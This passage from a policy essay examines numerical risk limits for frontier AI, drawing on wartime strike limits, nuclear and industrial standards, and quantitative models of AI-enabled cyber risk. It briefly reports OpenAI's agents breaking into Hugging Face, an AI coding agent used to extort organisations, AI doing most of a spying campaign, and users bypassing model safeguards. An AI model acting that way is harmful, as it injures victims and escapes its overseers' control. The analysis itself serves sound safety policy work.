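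The limit also depends on an estimate, which can be badly wrong, and no approval level, even the pre-war ones, protects people whom the estimate misses. Israeli officers often assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood, which they judged from mobile phone signals. On 16 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a house in Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the estimate would have been four people. But relatives had moved in, and 52 people were there. At least 42 died, according to two surviving brothers.

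A limit of zero can fail in the same way. BuzzFeed News describes an American strike at Hatra, in Iraq, that killed civilians although the limit for that campaign was zero.

### Khlaaf and Myers West on the AI arms race

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies are using a supposed arms race to replace public safety limits with their own. They begin with Chauncey Starr, who helped develop the Hiroshima bomb and thought President Truman was right to use it. Starr nevertheless held that engineers in a democracy should estimate a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves.

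Starr also distinguished two ways of counting harm. One adds up the total, so one person disabled for a year counts the same as 365 people disabled for a day. The other places value on the individual and counts the first case as worse. Starr thought that autocracies and armies tend to use the first method, while democracies use a mixture of both. Khlaaf and Myers West say that Americans used such a mixture to set limits for nuclear power, through elected representatives, regulators and experts, even while competing with the Soviet Union.

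No public body has set equivalent limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own risk tolerances, citing competition with China and "speculative" existential risks as justification. Anyone who accepts the race as a reason for speed also accepts the companies' judgement of how many deaths are acceptable in exchange for it.

Khlaaf and Myers West call the next step "safety revisionism", in which AI developers keep the words of safety engineering but change their meaning. Engineers start with a public limit, then use a safety case to show that a system meets it. For example, the strictest of the four standard reliability levels allows a protective system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's framework used a safety case to help set the target. They make a similar complaint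 about general benchmarks, since aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft for particular conditions, not "vehicles" in general.

They also think the race argument is self-defeating, because armed forces that adopt poorly tested models take on new weaknesses, such as tampered training data, which an enemy can exploit. Lower military standards may then spread to civilian uses such as policing or power grids, because military and civilian standards influence each other. They propose that new bodies of legislators, judges and civil society set limits for AI, including how many deaths society accepts and whom the limits protect. Armed forces would meanwhile keep their existing testing methods.

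In April 2025 Khlaaf and Myers West described claims about AI's military value as largely unsubstantiated, and called AI a support function, not a weapon. That part of their argument looks weaker now, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face and its Astra model has reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Rivalry over such abilities is more than hype, but that doesn't show that companies should choose the limits.

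### What the wartime cases do to the argument

The wartime cases do not fit Khlaaf and Myers West's history. The Manhattan Project's physicists settled the question of atmospheric ignition among themselves, and Compton's supposed limit became public 14 years after the test. The publicly debated limits came later and applied to civilian power stations. The relevant contrast may therefore be between civilian and military technology, and the Cold War may have little to do with it. Arguments from competition can affect civilian rules too, since the NRC cited competition in AI when it proposed loosening its radiation rules in 2026.

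Democracies also let insiders choose the limits on civilian deaths, and told the public little about those limits. Unlike AI companies, American and Israeli officers at least answer to elected governments. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about which of them should decide how the military may use Anthropic's models.

The cases do support the warning that fear of a rival can loosen a limit. Israel's leaders raised their limit on the first day of a war they considered existential and only partly reversed the change. Many AI developers also describe their race as existential. If they set their own limits, those limits could change just as fast, and outsiders might learn the reasons only later, from leaks.

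Compton is a partial counterexample. If his account is accurate, he was an insider in a desperate race who still set a limit on the risk he would accept. But he never had to choose between that limit and the bomb, because the calculated risk fell below it.

### The death toll of delay

The opposing argument is that caution can also lead to deaths. Leo Szilard, who helped start the American bomb project, was willing to drop an atomic bomb on Germany because he thought a Nazi victory would destroy more lives, according to a review of Compton's memoirs by Hillaby (1956). Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America makes a related argument for Israel's use of AI. He told the NZ Herald that technological superiority "is what keeps Israel safe" and that finding targets faster shortens the fighting. Applied to AI safety policies, the argument is that a limit that delays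 an American developer could let China gain a decisive weapon first.

This is a serious argument, and it can be put in numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose that a six-month delay lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point, and that a rival's victory would kill 5 million people. The delay raises the chance of that victory by one point in a close race, but by only 0.1 points if the rival is far behind.

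| | Expected deaths the delay prevents | Expected deaths the delay causes |
|---|---|---|
| Close race, accident would kill 1 million | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Rival far behind, accident would kill 1 million | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Close race, accident would kill 8 billion | 80 million | 50,000 |

Delay is the worse choice only in the first row. The third row reflects Compton's reasoning that no enemy victory is as bad as the end of humanity. But this reasoning assumes that the rival would not cause the same accident. If Teller's fear had been right, a German test could have ignited the atmosphere as easily as an American one, so the danger would have remained even if the Americans had stopped. Similarly, if a careless rival would build the same dangerous AI six months later, delay may prevent few deaths or none. In that case, warning the rival or reaching an agreement with it would do more good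 than racing or stopping unilaterally.

The argument from an arms race depends mainly on how close the rival is, and the Americans misjudged this badly in the 1940s. Ord writes that German scientists mismeasured graphite, which they could have used in a reactor, and relied instead on heavy water from a single plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Germans also seem never to have considered the kind of uranium bomb that works. Nobody in Washington could be sure of this in 1942, but the race stopped being a reason for the project when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans tested their bomb two months later.

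The argument for speed also depends on whether going faster keeps the lead. Soviet spies obtained detailed American designs, so American work helped the next rival catch up. An AI developer that hurries while its models are easy to steal could likewise help China catch up. Evidence on how often attackers steal model weights, and how quickly rivals reproduce a new ability without theft, would show how much a developer gains by moving six months faster.

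The last uncertainty is how much a delay improves safety. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's pause on general releases in November offer some evidence. If the companies publish which dangers they found or fixed during the pauses, and how much ground they lost to competitors, others could begin to replace the invented figures in the table. Without that information, a company that cites the race is asking the public to trust its estimates of both the rival and the risk.

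## Proposals for a numerical risk limit on frontier AI

None of the company policies or laws described so far limits how often a catastrophe may happen. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving rules from such a limit that a company can apply when it tests a model. They thought that decisions about AI should be based on a risk limit, but that estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to be the only basis for those decisions.

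### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

The method starts with a risk threshold for a particular kind of harm over a particular period. Analysts then build a risk model that maps the ways an AI system's abilities could lead to that harm and estimates how likely each one is. They use this model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company can then mostly test for that ability instead of recalculating the risk before every decision. American nuclear regulators similarly use limits on core damage to keep the risk to people living nearby within their safety goals.

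*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a measurable threshold for safeguards, pairing each level of ability with the minimum strength of safeguards it requires. The risk limit, the level of ability and the strength of the safeguards are linked, so any two determine the third.

Suppose that 20 groups a year try to use a model for an attack that would kill 50 people (both figures are invented). The next table shows the share of those groups that safeguards would have to stop to meet two industrial limits on how often an accident may kill 50 people, the British criterion of 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year and the Dutch line of 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year.

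| Extra chance of success the model gives each group | Attacks per year without safeguards | Groups to stop, British limit | Groups to stop, Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | None | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 90% | 99.98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 99% | 99.998% |

Under the British limit, the first row marks the capability threshold, because any model more helpful than the one in that row needs safeguards. Under the Dutch limit, even the model in the first row would be allowed to let through only one group in 500. OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests for forbidden hacking help, so any model that the public can use may be unable to meet the requirements in the Dutch column.

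The first column is hard to fill in because no test measures how much a model raises a terrorist's chance of success. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts in a structured survey. The experts might say, for example, which cybersecurity task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. The reliability of the capability threshold then depends on the experts' judgment.

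Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in starting from risk. A company that sets its thresholds separately might unknowingly accept ten expected deaths a year from hacking and a thousand from biology. Expressing both risks in a common unit would expose the difference. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, developers have a reason to look for cheaper and better ones.

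They still want the limit to inform decisions, not determine them. If an estimate exceeded it, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold that its estimates suggested was too lax, if the capability had large benefits or there was good reason to distrust the estimates. This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it leaves a company almost as free as it is now. A limit would constrain companies much more if exceeding it let a regulator veto the release.

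### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Campos and colleagues agree, and say regulators should do so through "democratically legitimate processes". They point to American aviation, where the government set the limit at one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours (about 114,000 years of continuous flight). Until AI has such a regulator, they want developers to publish their own limit, consult the public about it, and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

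To illustrate the form a limit could take, Campos and colleagues give as an example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That limit would allow such an event about once a decade. HSE treats an industrial accident that kills 50 people as intolerable at one five-hundredth of that frequency. A company that published a limit as lenient as the one in the example could still truthfully say that it had a quantitative risk limit.

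*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments cannot leave the choice of thresholds to industry alone, because companies and the public accept different levels of risk. Countries differ too, since damage that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. The paper cites a 2024 survey of AI experts by Uuk and colleagues, in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Almost 97% thought it technically feasible to halt a model's development or release immediately once it crossed a threshold. The survey is evidence of what specialists want, which may not be what the public would accept.

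Raman and colleagues propose that developers estimate the risk of single catastrophic events, that researchers and civil society assess slower harms such as large-scale discrimination, and that regulators decide how much harm is acceptable. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a wide safety margin. For example, a developer that plans to let anyone download a model might set the threshold halfway to a human expert's ability, because it cannot recall the copies. Raman and colleagues would also ignore a model's built-in safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can easily get around them.

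Their own recommended thresholds mostly describe abilities, such as being "substantially more useful" than existing sources to someone planning a chemical or biological attack. Their examples of how a number would fit into a threshold use the placeholders "x%" and "y%".

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which regulators would require developers to model their risks and independent experts would audit the results. Regulators would then compare the results with a limit set in advance before certifying a system for release. This process resembles nuclear licensing, and it would address the main complaint about current policies, which is that companies set their own limits and judge their own compliance. Touzet and colleagues deliberately leave the level of the limit to policymakers.

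### An estimate of ransomware losses

A limit is of little use unless someone can estimate the risk. The most detailed attempt for AI comes from SaferAI, the organisation that scored the company policies. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, gangs of about ten people use ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, against companies with 75 to 250 employees.

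Murray and colleagues first estimated that losses without AI would be about $102 million a year. They multiplied four assumed values: 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a cost of about $0.8 million per success.

These inputs are rough. Murray and colleagues put the number of gangs between 1 and 40. Three ways of estimating the attempts per gang gave 150, 350 and 400, but they chose 200 because they gave most weight to how much work ten people can do. As a check, they scaled up the gangs' calculated income to cover about 3,000 ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year, compared with $813 million in known ransom payments in 2024. This gives the baseline some support, but it doesn't test the estimates of what AI adds.

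To estimate AI's effect, they used two sets of hacking tests. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to estimate how each input would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve test tasks of increasing difficulty. Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this one scenario, and then discuss and revise them. Since nobody could do this for thousands of inputs, Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. A human expert then looked for implausible answers. The simulated experts' answers gave these yearly losses:

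| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A system that solves all the test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. This range may still be too narrow, because the human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

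If a regulator limited the expected losses from this crime to $1 billion a year, the most likely figure for late 2025 would be about a tenth of the limit, but the 95th percentile would be well over it. Raman and colleagues advise deciding whether the average estimate or the upper end of the range has to be below the threshold. With a range this wide, that decision could matter as much as the threshold itself.

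Whether harm is counted per incident or in total also matters. At about $0.8 million per attack, losses of $1.75 billion would mean more than 2,000 attacks. Each would fall far below the $1 billion in a single incident that California and New York call a catastrophe, so a harm definition based on single incidents would exclude the entire loss.

AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It seemed to lower the risk from the most capable state spies and from ransomware gangs that attack large companies. According to the simulated experts, the AI tools of 2025 might get in a skilled attacker's way, which is possible. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the high values lowers an average even if the real risk is unchanged, so part of the apparent fall is an artefact of the method.

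Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The first row is also out of date because OpenAI has since released a model that meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The second row is probably closer to what attackers could do with today's best models if they got past the safeguards.

### Bayesian networks for cyber threats

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of risk model. They object that company thresholds treat danger as yes-or-no and rely on words such as "meaningful" and "significant". They found a few numerical thresholds. Magic, for example, has one for models that make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. But these figures describe how much a model helps an attacker, not how likely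 harm is.

Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. Suppose, in an invented network with two variables, there is a 30% chance that a model gives expert-level help. An attack succeeds 10% of the time with such help and 2% of the time without it. The overall chance of success is 0.3 × 10% plus 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. If new tests raise the chance of expert-level help to 80%, the overall chance rises to 8.4%. This would exceed a limit of 5% and trigger a response, such as a pause or an audit.

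Analysts can also use the network to learn from incidents, by reasoning from an outcome back to its likely causes. If an attack succeeds before anyone has run the new tests, the estimated chance that the model gives expert-level help rises from 30% to 68%, because attacks are more likely to succeed with that help.

A real network would take its inputs from model tests, specialists' attempts to misuse a model, past incidents and expert opinion. Where data is scarce, analysts could treat an expert's judgement as if it were data from a sample, and assume a larger sample when the expert is more confident. Jackson, Raman and colleagues illustrate the approach with phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages, but they do not propose a single definitive threshold.

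Networks soon become hard to fill in. If a variable depends on five others, each with three possible states, someone has to supply probabilities for 243 combinations. The standard kind of network also cannot contain loops, so it is hard to use for representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

A September 2026 workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues compares this approach with SaferAI's, and its authors include developers of both. SaferAI's method describes a particular attack in more detail, while the network better represents how the causes of harm depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues warn that results will be difficult to compare if two teams model the same danger with different structures. Most current models also assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. With ten inputs, this ignores 45 possible pairwise relationships.

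### Industrial limits and AI harm definitions

If regulators wanted a limit now, they might copy one from industry, as most regulators have before. The laws in California and New York define harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and OpenAI's policy refers to thousands killed or gravely injured. The next table shows how often industrial limits would allow accidents of about those sizes, counting only deaths.

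| Deaths | British criterion (per year) | Dutch line (per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ | 10,000 |

HSE set only the first British figure. The second comes from extending the first along a line of slope −1. The Dutch line has a slope of −2, so the gap between the countries widens.

The limit also depends on which British source is used. Under the older British line for transporting dangerous substances, a risk of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable only above 10⁻⁴ a year. Koessler and colleagues report that under the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, 10⁻⁹ is unacceptable and 10⁻¹¹ is acceptable. A company told to meet "the industrial standard" for 1,000 deaths could therefore choose between upper limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

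Murray and colleagues' range for ransomware losses spanned a factor of about 200, which is less than the gap between the British and Dutch limits at 50 deaths. Uncertainty about the limit can therefore be as serious an obstacle as uncertainty about the risk. However, ransomware is a common crime with many victims to count, and an estimate for a biological attack would be much less certain.

It is also doubtful that the industrial figures apply to AI at all, because they are limits for one site and AI has no obvious equivalent. If 1,000 Dutch sites were each exactly at the limit for accidents with 50 deaths, the country would be allowing 4 × 10⁻⁴ such accidents a year. A regulator who treated all frontier AI as one site would set a limit 1,000 times stricter than one who compared it with all those sites together. If each model counted as a site, a company could be allowed ten times the risk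 by releasing ten models, much as Dutch chemical companies could gain by splitting a complex into two sites.

Industrial limits also assume the harm is local. American nuclear regulators, for example, consider the population within 50 miles of a plant when they assess societal risk. People anywhere in the world can use an AI model, or be attacked with its help. Applying the familiar individual risk limit of one in a million a year to everyone on Earth would allow about 8,000 expected deaths a year from a single source, so such a limit does little to control a danger spread so widely.

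Even the period for calculating risk is harder to choose. Koessler and colleagues say that 12 months would suit a company's planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, and the calculation would leave out any harm that came after the 12 months.

Finally, engineers can estimate a chemical plant's risk partly from records of pipes, valves and pumps that have failed elsewhere, but nobody has comparable records for the ways an AI system might help an attacker or escape control. The industrial limits can still show how low other dangerous industries must keep their risk, but a regulator could not simply adopt one of them for AI.

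### What experts think the risk is

The limits on individual risk give a simpler comparison for an event that would kill everyone, because each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, wherever that person lives.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year if spread evenly over the century. If the whole 5% were extinction, each person's annual risk of death from AI would be about five times the British limit for people living near an industrial plant and 500 times the Dutch limit.

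Some prominent figures have given higher estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years. The lower figure would average about 0.35% a year, 35 times the British limit. In September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, though he gave no period and the phrase could cover outcomes short of extinction.

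These estimates are opinions, and none comes from a risk model that an outsider could check. They also concern AI as a whole, while a single developer would be responsible for only part of the risk. But the gap is large enough that these qualifications may not close it. If the researchers' median answer is right as an estimate of extinction risk, AI development would not meet the standard for a British chemical plant. A company leader who shares that estimate needs a different justification for continuing, such as the benefits of AI or the danger of leaving it to less careful rivals.

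### Objections to a numerical limit

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that AI risk is hard to estimate. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s also had few accidents to learn from, so they estimated the risk of an accident by combining the failure rates of a reactor's parts. That method works less well for AI, because it relies on engineers being able to list the main ways a system might fail, and an AI system has no separately designed parts with known failure rates.

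The record of AI incidents is growing, at least for cyberattacks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. A criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, and a Chinese state-sponsored group later had AI carry out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting information on near misses and small-scale harm as well. Progress will be slow while incident databases omit AI's contribution, as software vulnerability databases typically do, according to the workshop paper. For loss of control, a useful estimate of frequency may not be available until it is too late to act on it.

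Human adversaries are another difficulty because, unlike faulty equipment, they can look for the weakest defences and attack there. Their behaviour can also change the inputs to a risk model quickly. In one survey that Murray and colleagues used for their ransomware model, the average ransom payment halved in a year. They did not model in detail how defenders would respond to AI, and they assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards. Both choices probably make their estimates too high, which is safer than making them too low. Nuclear reactors face adversaries too. The American reactor committee allowed for sabotage partly by adding a separate limit on large releases, and a second limit of this kind would also be reasonable for AI.

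Numbers can also look more exact than they are. Murray and colleagues reply that a published figure, unlike a rating such as "low", lets experts find exactly where they disagree. If one expert expects 10 gangs and another expects 40, they can look for evidence on the number of gangs. This is a good argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for a binding limit, because once a release depends on the number, the developer has a reason to choose inputs that lower it. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate separate stages of an attack, so that no one person can control the total. A regulator would probably have to make its own estimates as well.

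The harm might also have no upper bound, in which case a cost-benefit test such as ALARP doesn't work. A risk threshold doesn't need that test. Campos and colleagues would let regulators describe a disaster in words and set a numerical limit only on its probability. Someone would still have to choose that limit, and if it were very low, no accident record could show that a company had met it.

Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all use fixed requirements as well as probability estimates to deal with unacceptable events. For example, a British reactor needs a hardwired backup no matter how reliable its safety software appears. Current AI systems offer few such guarantees because developers train them instead of designing their inner workings. Touzet and colleagues want more research into systems whose safety people can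 verify. Until that research succeeds, the fixed requirements would have to apply to the things around the model, such as its internet access.

A limit on harm does not account for benefits, and a model that helps terrorists might also help to cure diseases. Raman and colleagues think no benefit could justify an intolerable risk, while Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for an activity with greater benefits. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because whoever decides where "intolerable" begins must already have some idea of the benefits society would give up. Raman and colleagues also want regulators to weigh benefits against risks below that point.

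Koessler and colleagues describe using two risk thresholds, as Britain does for industrial risk. Above the upper threshold, risk would be unacceptable whatever the benefits. Between the two, a developer would have to reduce risk until it was "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The public would have to agree on two numbers instead of one, but a mistake in the upper number would do less damage, because developers between the two thresholds would still have to make their models safer.
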